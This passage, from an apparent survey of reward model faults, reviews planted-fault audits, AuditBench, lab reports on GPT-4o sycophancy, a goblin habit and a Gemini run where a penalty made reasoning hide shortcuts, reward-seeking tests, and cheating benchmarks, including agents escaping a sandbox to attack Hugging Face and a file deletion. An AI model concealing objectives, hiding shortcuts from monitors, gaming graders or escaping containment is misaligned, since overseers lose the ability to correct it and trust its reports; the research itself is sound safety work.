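The two methods that slowed the spread of the word also lost much of the improvement in quality. None of the methods solved the problem, and their designs suggest why. The word helped to predict the labels, so InfoRM would not be expected to discard it. WARM averages reward models that had all learned from the same skewed pairs. RRM's extra pairs reduced the imbalance but did not remove it. In its enlarged dataset, "AI" appeared only in the chosen reply in 10.3% of pairs and only in the rejected reply in 4.1%.

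The researchers also collected new preference pairs from the improved policy and retrained the reward model over five rounds. By the fifth round, both replies contained "AI" in 65% of the pairs, up from 3%. Such pairs carry almost no information about whether the word is good or bad. The word spread much more slowly in that round, but the win rate also rose more slowly.

What the data lacked was good replies without the word, but a developer can add those only after identifying the word.

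Hahm and colleagues therefore looked for a warning sign that doesn't require this knowledge. For each prompt, they sampled 512 replies and checked whether these fell into two distinct groups, one scoring higher than the other. The test flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the tampered policy and only 2 of 200 for an ordinary one. The most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts was "can you", so the test could have led an investigator to the trigger. The test was poor at identifying individual prompts, since 56% of those it flagged did not contain the phrase.

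### A blind audit

Hahm and colleagues knew to count the word "AI" because they had planted it. In a 2025 Anthropic study, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether investigators could find a planted fault without being told what it was.

They first trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents, such as news articles and paper abstracts, about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make. According to these documents, reward models overrate recipes that contain chocolate, for instance, and mark down replies that advise seeing a doctor. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors, first with examples and then by reinforcement learning on a simulated reward with those errors. One of the 47 was a severe penalty for admitting that faulty rewards might affect the model's behaviour, so the training also taught the model to conceal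 what it was doing.

The model also began to exploit the other five errors, although this second stage had not rewarded it for that. It even responded to errors described only in its prompt. When the prompt included a news article saying that reward models give higher scores to answers with code blocks, the model sometimes put a needless code block into its answer to an unrelated question. A version trained without the invented documents did both much less. The model had evidently learned to act on information about what reward models favor, rather than learning a fixed list of habits. Correcting the 47 rewarded errors might therefore have left others in place.

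Four teams who knew none of this then investigated the model. They had to explain its odd habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem itself, and list other behaviours with the same cause. To succeed, they had to trace the habit to errors in reward models and identify more than 90% of the 52 errors. The table shows how many hours passed before a team discovered that the model had information about the errors.

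| Team | Access | How it found the cause | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | Internal features led to the invented documents | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | Odd behaviours led to internal features, then to the documents | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, no sparse autoencoders | Prompts that drew out hidden information, then a keyword search | 10 |
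| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Did not find it | over 70 |

A sparse autoencoder splits a network's internal activity into features, which researchers interpret by looking at the texts that activate each one most strongly. Only one member of Team 1 worked on the problem. That person gave the model a sentence saying that the assistant showed worrying behaviour, and inspected the features that became active. One of these features was also active on the invented documents, which made up about one in 10,000 texts in the pretraining data given to the first three teams.

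Team 3 wrote the start of the model's reply as a private note about what the model should avoid mentioning. Some of the model's continuations referred to reward models and to an Oxford study, the fictional source of the 52 errors. The team was about to search the data for these terms when it found the documents through a fictional name used repeatedly by the model that had written them.

Team 4, whose members came from outside Anthropic, noticed several strange behaviours but identified fewer than 15% of the 52. It could not rule out that someone had trained the model to show each of them. The training data would have settled this, since it contained no examples of some of the behaviours. Even without the data, the team could have got the model to list all 52 errors by asking directly about the Oxford study, but it had no reason to ask.

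The result mainly shows the value of access to training data. Marks and colleagues later ran an ordinary text search with Team 1's sentence, without using the model, and one of the invented documents came 20th in the results. Sparse autoencoders had an advantage when the search started from an example of the odd behaviour, such as a recipe with unwanted chocolate, because text searches from such examples usually failed. The teams' times are not a reliable ranking of the methods, because there were only four teams and they differed in size and background.

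### The open replication

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B and released the model and data. They used the same invented documents but replaced reinforcement learning with DPO. The model again learned to exploit five errors left out of this second stage. Training only on examples of high-scoring replies made the model exploit those errors less. The response to newly described errors was weaker than in the original experiment. Llama exploited them only slightly more when an article attributed them to reward models than when it attributed them to others, such as mathematicians, and the difference could have been due to chance.

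The new model was better at concealment. Marks and colleagues had found that their original model revealed crucial information in 11.4% of attempts when it continued ordinary text about the assistant, outside the chat format, and in 1.2% when it wrote the user's side of a conversation. In the replication, both methods almost never worked after the model was trained to conceal. Auditors therefore cannot count on the kind of leaks that helped Team 3.

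Sheshadri and colleagues found a possible internal sign of the planted biases. One feature was active when the model quoted a country's population for no reason, added needless decimal places or recommended films, all of which exploited errors from the list. The feature came from a sparse autoencoder that existed before the experiment and had not been trained on the invented documents. But it is also active on ordinary text about chemistry and technology. There was no blind audit this time, so it is unclear whether an investigator would have recognised the feature's importance.

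### How much the way of planting matters

AI agents can repeat an audit many times, which human teams cannot do once they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that an agent with similar tools solved the Anthropic game in 13% of attempts. The agent tended to fixate on its early guesses. Pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised the success rate to 42%.

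In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended the test to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, agreeing with users who are wrong, and faking solutions to programming problems. They planted each behaviour with either documents that described it or example conversations that showed it, then gave the models weaker or stronger training to conceal it. An agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right.

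The average success rate was 51.3% for models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, and 22.2% for models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. On this harder group, no additional tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. The agents also misread good evidence. Summaries of one model's conversations plainly described it becoming increasingly enthusiastic, but agents mistook this for sycophancy.

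### From planted faults to natural ones

Experiments with planted faults can show that a mechanism works, but not how often it operates in ordinary training. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether their effect arises without deliberate preparation. Their main experiment used an extreme contrast between helpful and dangerous replies, which few real datasets would contain. The version in which the replies differed slightly in quality is closer to ordinary conditions, and the word still became three times as common. They also cite a 2024 study by Fulay and colleagues in which reward models trained to prefer truthful statements showed a political bias that nobody had planted.

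The harder objection is that experimenters know what to measure. Nobody would count the word "AI" in a new model's replies without a reason to suspect it. The blind audit partly answers this, because three teams found a fault they could not have named in advance, but all three found it through documents that described it explicitly. If a natural fault comes from thousands of slightly skewed comparisons, there may be no such document, and each comparison may look reasonable by itself. The gap in AuditBench between models trained on documents and models trained on conversations also suggests that such a fault would be harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues add that even their harder models may be easier to audit than a model whose fault emerged gradually from broad training.

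In other respects, natural faults could be easier to find. Marks and colleagues trained their model to hide its objective, which they acknowledge may be unrealistic. A model that has picked up a reward model's preference for a word has no such training. In AuditBench, agents using only conversation reliably found habits that show up in ordinary replies, such as flattery. An evaluator may also not need to know the cause of a fault. Team 4 failed because it could not explain what it saw, but a developer who notices chocolate in a salad dressing can add comparisons that penalise it without knowing why the model included it.

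Researchers can also use planted faults to measure how often audits fail. If an audit finds nothing in an ordinary model, the model may be sound or the audit may have missed something, but if a fault was planted, the audit must have missed it. The agents in AuditBench missed the planted fault about half of the time on the easiest group of models and nearly four fifths of the time on the hardest. Nobody yet knows which group a model with a natural fault would resemble.

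## Reports from AI laboratories on reward faults in their own models

OpenAI and Google have both described faults that arose in their own training without anyone introducing them on purpose. These case reports cover only faults that a company noticed and chose to publish, so they can't show how common such faults are. They also establish causes less firmly than a controlled experiment would. But they describe which tests a faulty model passed and how people eventually noticed the problem.

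### User approval as both reward and test

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT clearly more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI trains its chat models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, including whether a reply is correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. During training the policy writes new replies that no user has rated, so this signal presumably came from a network that predicts ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update, taken together, weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.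 It adds that user ratings sometimes favour more agreeable replies.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal gives a balanced reply 0.6 and a flattering reply 0.4, while the predicted user rating is 0.6 for the balanced reply and 0.8 for the flattering one. The policy trains on

reward = primary signal + w × predicted rating

At w = 0.5, the balanced reply earns 0.9 and the flattering reply 0.8. At w = 1.5, the balanced reply earns 1.5 and the flattering reply 1.6, so training now favours flattery. Neither signal has become less accurate, so a developer who checked each one's held-out accuracy separately would see no change.

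Before launching the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which use fixed datasets to measure personality and skills such as maths and coding. The results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. No test in the deployment process tracked sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while and researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

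OpenAI also ran an A/B test, a closed-loop test in which a small number of users tried the new model. But such tests measure thumbs ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and patterns of use. The thumbs ratings are the same kind of data as the new reward signal, and the other two measures also largely reflect whether people like the model. In the example above, the flattering reply gets the better rating whatever the value of w, so an A/B test based on ratings would favour a flattering model even if the flattery did harm.

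The good A/B result was therefore evidence that the model had learned to please users, but only weak evidence that it served them well, because the test had no other measure of their interests. Casper and colleagues had predicted this kind of correlated failure.

The only warning before launch came from OpenAI's expert testers, some of whom felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The testers know OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy, so they were judging the model by something other than whether they enjoyed talking to it. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable numbers and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

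After the release, OpenAI spent two days watching early use and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday 27 April it could see that something was wrong. OpenAI does not explain why user feedback helped to reveal the fault after earlier helping to hide it. Perhaps written complaints and public discussion could describe a problem that a thumbs rating for a single reply could not.

OpenAI's explanation of the cause is tentative, and the company calls it an early assessment. The same update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. To isolate the effect of the thumbs signal, OpenAI would have to repeat the training without it and keep everything else the same, and it does not report doing this. The weakness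 of the A/B test is better established because it follows from what the test measured.

OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its deployment process. It also promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the A/B results are good and the only evidence against the model is qualitative. Unlike the sycophancy tests, this change to the launch rule could also help with faults that nobody has written a test for.

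### A habit that spread from one personality

A second OpenAI case was harmless, but the company traced it much further. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. The habit developed gradually, without a drop in any evaluation score or a jump in any training metric.

In November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check for particular verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release of GPT-5.1, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase did not seem especially alarming at the time.

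A few months later, staff and users noticed a larger increase with GPT-5.4, and a new analysis found it concentrated in Nerdy, one of the personalities that ChatGPT let users choose. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT. The instructions for Nerdy asked for playful language, which explains part of the difference but not why mentions of goblins had become more common from one model to the next.

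OpenAI therefore examined the rewards, using its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, it tended to score the outputs with creature words higher.

The figure counts datasets, not outputs, and OpenAI does not give the size of the difference in score. The outputs being compared could also differ in more than one word. The reward may have favoured a playful style in which goblins were common, rather than the goblins themselves, just as the word "AI" spread in Hahm and colleagues' experiments because it came with better replies. A later search of training data fits this broader explanation, because it turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as well. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

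The Nerdy reward applied only when the prompt asked for that personality, but the creatures also appeared in other conversations. To test whether the reward had caused this, OpenAI tracked mentions of the creatures during training with and without the Nerdy prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. For example, if they doubled from 2% to 4% of responses with the prompt, they might double from 0.02% to 0.04% without it. A reward for one kind of prompt can therefore change a policy's behaviour on prompts where it was never applied.

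Later training could reinforce the habit. Developers reuse some of a model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate the replies it is given. If those outputs mention goblins more often than usual, the next model learns to do the same, and its outputs may become examples in turn. OpenAI found many creature words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. That model never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Removing a faulty reward may therefore not remove the habit if its effects are already in the data.

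The cause is better established here than in the GPT-4o case. The words were concentrated in one personality, the reward for that personality scored them higher, and mentions increased during training. The evidence is less direct for why the habit spread to other conversations. OpenAI concludes that it probably transferred from Nerdy training, but does not report a training run that removed only the Nerdy reward.

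OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so OpenAI gave that model an instruction in Codex to suppress the habit.

A word count doesn't depend on the reward that encouraged the word, as in the experiment with the planted word "AI". But someone had to think of counting goblins, and finding the source took several months and several models. A goblin in an answer about software is easy to notice, whereas a colleague would be much less likely to ask for a count if a model sounded slightly too certain or left out a caveat a little more often.

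### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning is one of the main tools for catching faults. A developer can read it, or have another model read it, to see whether the policy is taking a shortcut, such as satisfying an automatic check without doing the task.

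The detailed figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Google analysed a small training run that was not part of any production model.

| Measure | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning (start = 100) | 100 | 39 |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions (start = 100) | 100 | 126 |
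| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | 11.2% | 36.4% |

Judging by the solutions, shortcuts probably became more common, but a developer who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working, because terms related to hacking had become 61% less frequent there. If shortcuts rose by 26%, in line with the signs of them in the solutions, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. The number that the model didn't mention in its reasoning then rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80.

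Google has some evidence that the penalty caused the model to write less about shortcuts. A model might also stop writing about shortcuts because it has practised them enough to need less reasoning, but in a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model used language about hacking at a roughly constant rate throughout. A comparison of two runs cannot show how large the effect would be with another model or a different penalty. The result does not depend on whether a learned reward model or a fixed rule supplied the penalty.

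The reasoning had been a separate source of evidence about the policy's behaviour. Once the penalty applied to the reasoning, the policy could avoid the penalty by changing what it wrote. Lang and colleagues describe the same incentive in their theory, for an assistant that suppresses error messages. Google could see this because it had a second measure, taken from the solutions. Dragan and Popa cite this run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

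Leaving the reasoning out of training only partly protects it, because a policy may still be able to control what it writes there. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro shows more of this ability than any other current model on the CoTControl benchmark. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark did not exist yet.

### Policies that act on beliefs about the grader

An evaluation can share no labels, data or measurements with training and still give a misleading result if the policy behaves well only because it expects a grader to reward it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. A reward-seeking policy adjusts its behaviour to fit its beliefs about what its grader rewards, whether the grader is a reward model, a test or a monitor. Six of the paper's eight authors work at Apollo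 Research, a safety laboratory, and the other two at OpenAI.

In one example, a user asks for a random odd number, but the prompt also contains what looks like stray metadata about a grader that rewards even numbers. A version of an OpenAI model from late in training reasoned that it should produce an even number and answered 4.

Such reasoning is a poor measure because a policy can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is also unreliable, since the policy may not treat the statement as true. Højmark and colleagues instead change the policy's beliefs by training it on invented documents, such as academic papers, news articles and textbooks. Marks and colleagues used the same technique to give a model a hidden objective.

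The researchers make two copies of a model. The first learns from documents in which graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in the programming language Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary for-loops. The documents for the second copy reverse both preferences. Both copies then write code, and

grader gap = share of list comprehensions from the first copy − share from the second copy

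If the first copy uses list comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 50 percentage points towards the grader's preference. A model that followed the leadership's preference would have a negative gap.

The result can be interpreted only because the grader and the leadership have opposite preferences, so the model has to favour one of them. If the documents mentioned only the grader's preference for list comprehensions, a model might use more of them because it inferred that users liked them too, or because the documents had made them more familiar.

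Højmark and colleagues applied the method to several versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during one reinforcement learning run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from the early versions to the late ones, whether the opposing authority was the user, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU regulation. When the documents set two of these other authorities against each other, the gap stayed small and changed much less. Training had therefore made the model more responsive to graders rather than to authority in general.

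They then tested honesty instead of coding style. In one test, the policy has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needs to complete its task. In another, it faces negative consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports. One copy of the model had learned that graders reward finishing the task by any means while the leadership demands honesty, and the other copy had learned the reverse. The difference in honesty between the copies was small for an early version of o3 and large for a late version.

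If a late version of o3 inferred that a test rewarded honesty, it might keep its promises during the test and break them elsewhere, so an evaluation of the finished policy could miss the dishonesty. Højmark and colleagues add that further training against dishonesty might change only what such a policy believes about its graders.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose tendencies they already knew. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit faulty rewards. This version's average grader gap on list comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The gap grew much less for a version of Kimi K2.5 with similar training, which is consistent with Redwood's view that this model had learned to exploit rewards less strongly. Højmark and colleagues also trained three models, one to please the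 user, one to please the grader and one to please the leadership. On a set of short Python tasks, one of four coding tests, each model favoured the authority it had learned to please.

The o3 results come from a single training run and from versions that had not yet had safety training, so they do not show how reward-seeking the released model was. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. This is less direct evidence of reward-seeking, because a model can be aware of a grader without trying to please it.

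A policy can be reward-seeking even if the reward model scores everything correctly, and it might then behave differently where it expects no grading. If the reward model has a blind spot, a reward-seeking policy could infer it instead of finding it by trial and error. The model in the Anthropic audit had already shown some ability to do this.

### What outside evaluators may see and publish

Højmark and colleagues recommend looking for reward-seeking in versions of a model saved during training, not only after deployment. Outsiders can do this only if the developer gives them access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto the METR team's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access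 and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI described its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each works within an agreed scope, which can exclude important questions. The organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Gray Swan, a security company outside the AI laboratories, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. This public website shows the results of 17 safety benchmarks. The company writes the benchmarks, tests new models on them when the models are released, and publishes every result. It keeps the test items private so that they do not end up in training data. One benchmark covers sycophancy, which OpenAI's deployment tests did not cover in April 2025.

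Gray Swan's independence is limited because it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, as Faisal (2026) describes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. The company pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

### What a cheating rate measures

Gray Swan's benchmark for reward hacking gives AI agents ordinary tasks and measures how often they cheat. According to Faisal, cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent must free up space in storage that several teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

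The benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. The rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. The table shows some of the 20 models.

| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
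| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences between the models' rates could be due to chance. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, almost up to the measured rate for Gemini 4 Neon. The differences between the top and bottom of the table are far too large to be due to chance, so the models do behave very differently on the same tasks.

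Any such rate also depends on how well the evaluator can recognise cheating. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to monitor each agent's reasoning and actions, and treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm each successful case of cheating it reported, but warns that its figures reflect what its current tool detects and are not absolute claims about any model. If an agent has learned not to mention shortcuts, as in Google's training run, a monitor that relies on the agent's reasoning will miss more of them.

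*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds known loopholes into a set of coding tasks so that a program, rather than a judge, can detect whether an agent used one. This resembles the experiments with planted faults and has a similar limitation, because the program counts only the loopholes the researcher built in.

Even a perfectly measured cheating rate would not show why the agent cheats. A learned reward model may have given high scores to work that only looked finished. But developers also train coding agents on automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests, and an agent can learn to cheat from a gap in those checks without any learned reward model. The agent might also be reward-seeking or have misunderstood the task. In what NIST calls solution contamination, the immediate problem is in the test environment, where the agent finds information it was not supposed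 to have.

A serious incident in July 2026 is just as hard to attribute. Faisal reports that OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer. That scorer was part of the test, so the agents' behaviour does not show which training reward, if any, taught them to do this.

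A low rate of cheating is also ambiguous, since it may mean that a developer's rewards reliably penalise cheating or that a reward-seeking agent recognised the test. Private test items make it harder for a developer to train on the answers, but an agent may still guess that someone is grading it.

To link cheating to a reward model, an evaluator would need to score the cheating runs with that model and compare their scores with those of the honest runs they could replace, as Luo and colleagues did for their robots. A stronger test would retrain the same policy with a corrected reward. Gray Swan's published rates include neither comparison. METR's staff at Anthropic may be better placed to make one, if they can access the reward models and training runs.

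## Trials of remedies for missing failure data

A developer who finds a blind spot in a reward model can add the missing failures to the training data, use the model to search for more errors, lower its scores where it is unsure, or supplement those scores with rules and explicit safety judgements. The evidence for these remedies is uneven, partly because researchers often measure an improvement with the same rules or labels that produced it.

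### Adding failures by the thousand

A simulated robot can fail without breaking anything. In *RoboFailAtlas*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a general robot policy called π0.5 in two simulators and kept every attempt, collecting 124,354 across 85 tasks. Of these attempts, 69% failed.

Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled what went wrong and when in 29,500 of the attempts, and people checked some of its work. The labels cover 36 types of failure, including acting on the wrong object, disturbing an object the robot should leave alone, and spilling something when the task forbids it. Gemini's labels agreed with people's labels 82% of the time on a sample that both labelled.

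Zhao and colleagues trained a reward model to predict progress, success and these failure labels. During policy training, it scores the robot after each short sequence of movements:

reward = change in predicted progress + predicted success − penalty for failure types − penalty for unmet conditions

The second and fourth terms apply only at the end of an attempt. The penalty for each type of failure is at most 0.025 points, applied once per attempt, and all the penalties together total at most 0.10. A perfect attempt earns about 2 points, one for progress and one for success. A robot that completed the task but knocked over a protected vase would still earn about 1.975, far more than a careful robot that didn't finish. Lin and Brown's safety condition requires the careful robot to earn more.

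The researchers trained policies on five tasks and tested each policy in the same 100 simulated scenes per task. The AUROC in the table measures how well each reward model separated successes from failures on held-out attempts.

| Reward used in training | AUROC | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 38.0% |
| Simulator's own success signal | – | 40.8% |
| Predicted success only, from a larger training set | 0.997 | 38.6% |
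| Predicted progress and success | 0.995 | 40.0% |
| Predicted progress and success, with failure penalties | 0.995 | 50.6% |

The reward model with the highest AUROC produced the least improvement. The reward with failure penalties beat the simulator's signal by 9.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 16, although each policy came from a single training run. It isn't clear whether the penalties themselves caused the gain, because training on the failure labels could also have changed how this reward model judged progress.

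The success rates are independent of the reward model's scores, because the simulator decided whether each attempt succeeded. But the simulator also supplied the success labels for training, so its mistakes would affect both the labels and the success rates. In one recording, it counted the bread as in the pan while the gripper still seemed to be holding it. A more serious limitation is that Zhao and colleagues didn't count disturbed objects or spills in the trained policies' attempts, only successes, so the trial doesn't show that the penalties reduced either problem. Higher success doesn't rule out more failures of other kinds, since wrong-object failures rose along with success in the *CriticHack* drawer experiments.

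The benefit of training a reward model on failures from some tasks only partly carries over to others. When the researchers trained the model on ten tasks, its average error in predicting progress was 0.12 on those tasks but 0.18 across all 50, which implies about 0.19 on the 40 not used in training. Training on all 50 reduced the overall error to 0.10.

In the real-robot test, which did not use the reward model, a person took over from states in which the policy had failed, such as after a dropped block, and completed the task. A policy trained on these corrections succeeded about 7 percentage points more often than one trained on the same amount of ordinary extra demonstrations. With 100 trials per policy, chance could explain the difference.

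### Unsafe paths close to the human's

Researchers can also use failures to train a policy directly. In *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for paths that resemble the human driver's but are unsafe. For each recorded scene, they search a library of about 16,000 four-second paths and keep those that lie on average 0.3 to 1 metre from the human's path and score zero under NAVSIM's extended rules, for example because they cause a collision or leave the road. They found at least one such path for 86% of the training samples.

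The policy continues to imitate the human, but it also pays a penalty for planning a path too close to an unsafe one:

penalty = max(0, 0.9 × a − d)

Here a is the distance from the unsafe path to the human's path, and d is the distance from the unsafe path to the policy's plan. If the unsafe path is 0.8 metres from the human's, any plan less than 0.72 metres from the unsafe path is penalised. A plan identical to the human's incurs no penalty. Zhang and colleagues also train the network to rank the human's path above the unsafe ones in the same scene.

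Extra training that included unsafe paths raised the policy's score on a set of difficult NAVSIM scenes from 37.7 to 40.4. The same amount of extra training without unsafe paths gave 38.2. The NAVSIM rules that selected the unsafe paths also graded the result, so the measurement is not independent. The researchers also reported the best of seven settings they had compared on the same scenes.

The policy stayed on the road more often than DriveWAM, the policy it builds on. In the original scenes, its subscore for this was 94.4, compared with 88.7 for DriveWAM. Its subscore for avoiding collisions was slightly lower than DriveWAM's, at 96.6 compared with 96.8.

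Zhang and colleagues also ran the policy in HUGSIM, the closed-loop simulator, without training it there. This test is more independent because it uses other scenes and lets the car's mistakes build up, but its score covers many of the same faults.

| HUGSIM score | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveWAM | 64.0 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 12.6 | 27.2 |
| After training on unsafe paths | 81.7 | 15.8 | 14.2 | 10.8 | 30.6 |

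All of the overall gain came from the easy scenes. The policy did slightly worse in the dangerous scenes, where a remedy for missing failure data should help most.

### Searching with the reward model itself

The first two trials needed a simulator or written rules to identify failures. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, use a language reward model to find replies that it scores wrongly. Their method, REFORM, has six steps:

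1. Train a reward model on preference pairs in the usual way.
2. Select the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which are those that the reward model ranks correctly by the widest margins. Earlier work suggests that these pairs influence training most.
3. Write a new good reply for each selected pair. A policy trained on the preference data proposes the five most likely next tokens (words or parts of words). The reward model scores the unfinished reply with each token added, and the program chooses a token that keeps the score low and the text reasonably fluent. It repeats this until the reply is complete.
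4. Write a new bad reply in the opposite way. A policy trained on reversed labels proposes the tokens, and the program chooses those that keep the score high.
5. Keep only the replies that expose an error. A new good reply must score lower than the original bad one, or a new bad reply must score higher than the original good one.
6. Add the new pairs to the original data, with the labels they should have, and train another reward model from scratch.

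In one example, a user asks what to put in someone's shampoo bottle as a prank. The reward model gave 0.73 to the dataset's rejected reply, which suggests dirt and crushed vitamin tablets. It gave −3.56 to a long, badly spelled refusal that REFORM produced. The lower score evidently reflected the clumsy writing more than the refusal.

Pathmanathan and Huang tested REFORM on two datasets about helpfulness and safety. They had Llama 3 alter the test replies by padding them or by repeating, misspelling or fully capitalizing harmful words. On average, these changes reduced the new reward model's accuracy less than the original's, although it did slightly worse with capitals. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell only slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Retraining from scratch was essential, because only fine-tuning the existing reward model on the new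 pairs reduced its accuracy on the second dataset to 51.5%, barely better than guessing.

They then used the reward models for best-of-16 sampling, PPO and DPO. Gemini rated the resulting replies as slightly less harmful with the REFORM reward model than with the original. This test is fairly independent, because Gemini had not labelled the training pairs, but no person judged the replies. The test with altered replies is less independent, because its labels come from the original pairs and the errors that REFORM found and trained on also include long-winded, misspelled and oddly capitalised replies.

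The main weakness is in steps 3 and 4, which depend on the two policies to separate good replies from bad ones. Both policies learned this distinction from the same preference data as the reward model. If the data contain nothing about a certain kind of harm, the "good" policy may produce it, and step 6 would then train the reward model to prefer it. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest that people could label the new replies, but did not do this because of the cost.

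REFORM may be better suited to features that always appear together, such as good replies and the word "AI" in the experiment by Hahm and colleagues. A search for good replies with low scores would tend to find replies without the word, and so might produce the missing examples.

A developer who already knows which feature is misleading doesn't need to search. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, penalise a reward model when its scores correlate with features such as length or an agreeable tone. One of their penalties is the squared correlation, so a correlation of 0.4 gives a penalty of 0.16 before weighting. They report better accuracy on unfamiliar preference data. But a longer reply may actually be better, and the penalty can't distinguish that case from a shortcut.

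### Scoring cautiously where data are thin

Instead of finding the missing failures, a developer could lower the score of any behaviour that the reward model knows little about. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace the single score with a distribution of possible scores. The distribution can come from an ensemble, which is a group of separately trained reward models, or from one model that outputs both a mean and a variance. The policy then trains on

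cautious score = −β × log(average of e^(−r/β))

where the average runs over the possible scores r. For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², this is exactly μ − σ²/(2β). Hahami and colleagues use the same β as in the KL penalty, though they note that a developer could set the two separately.
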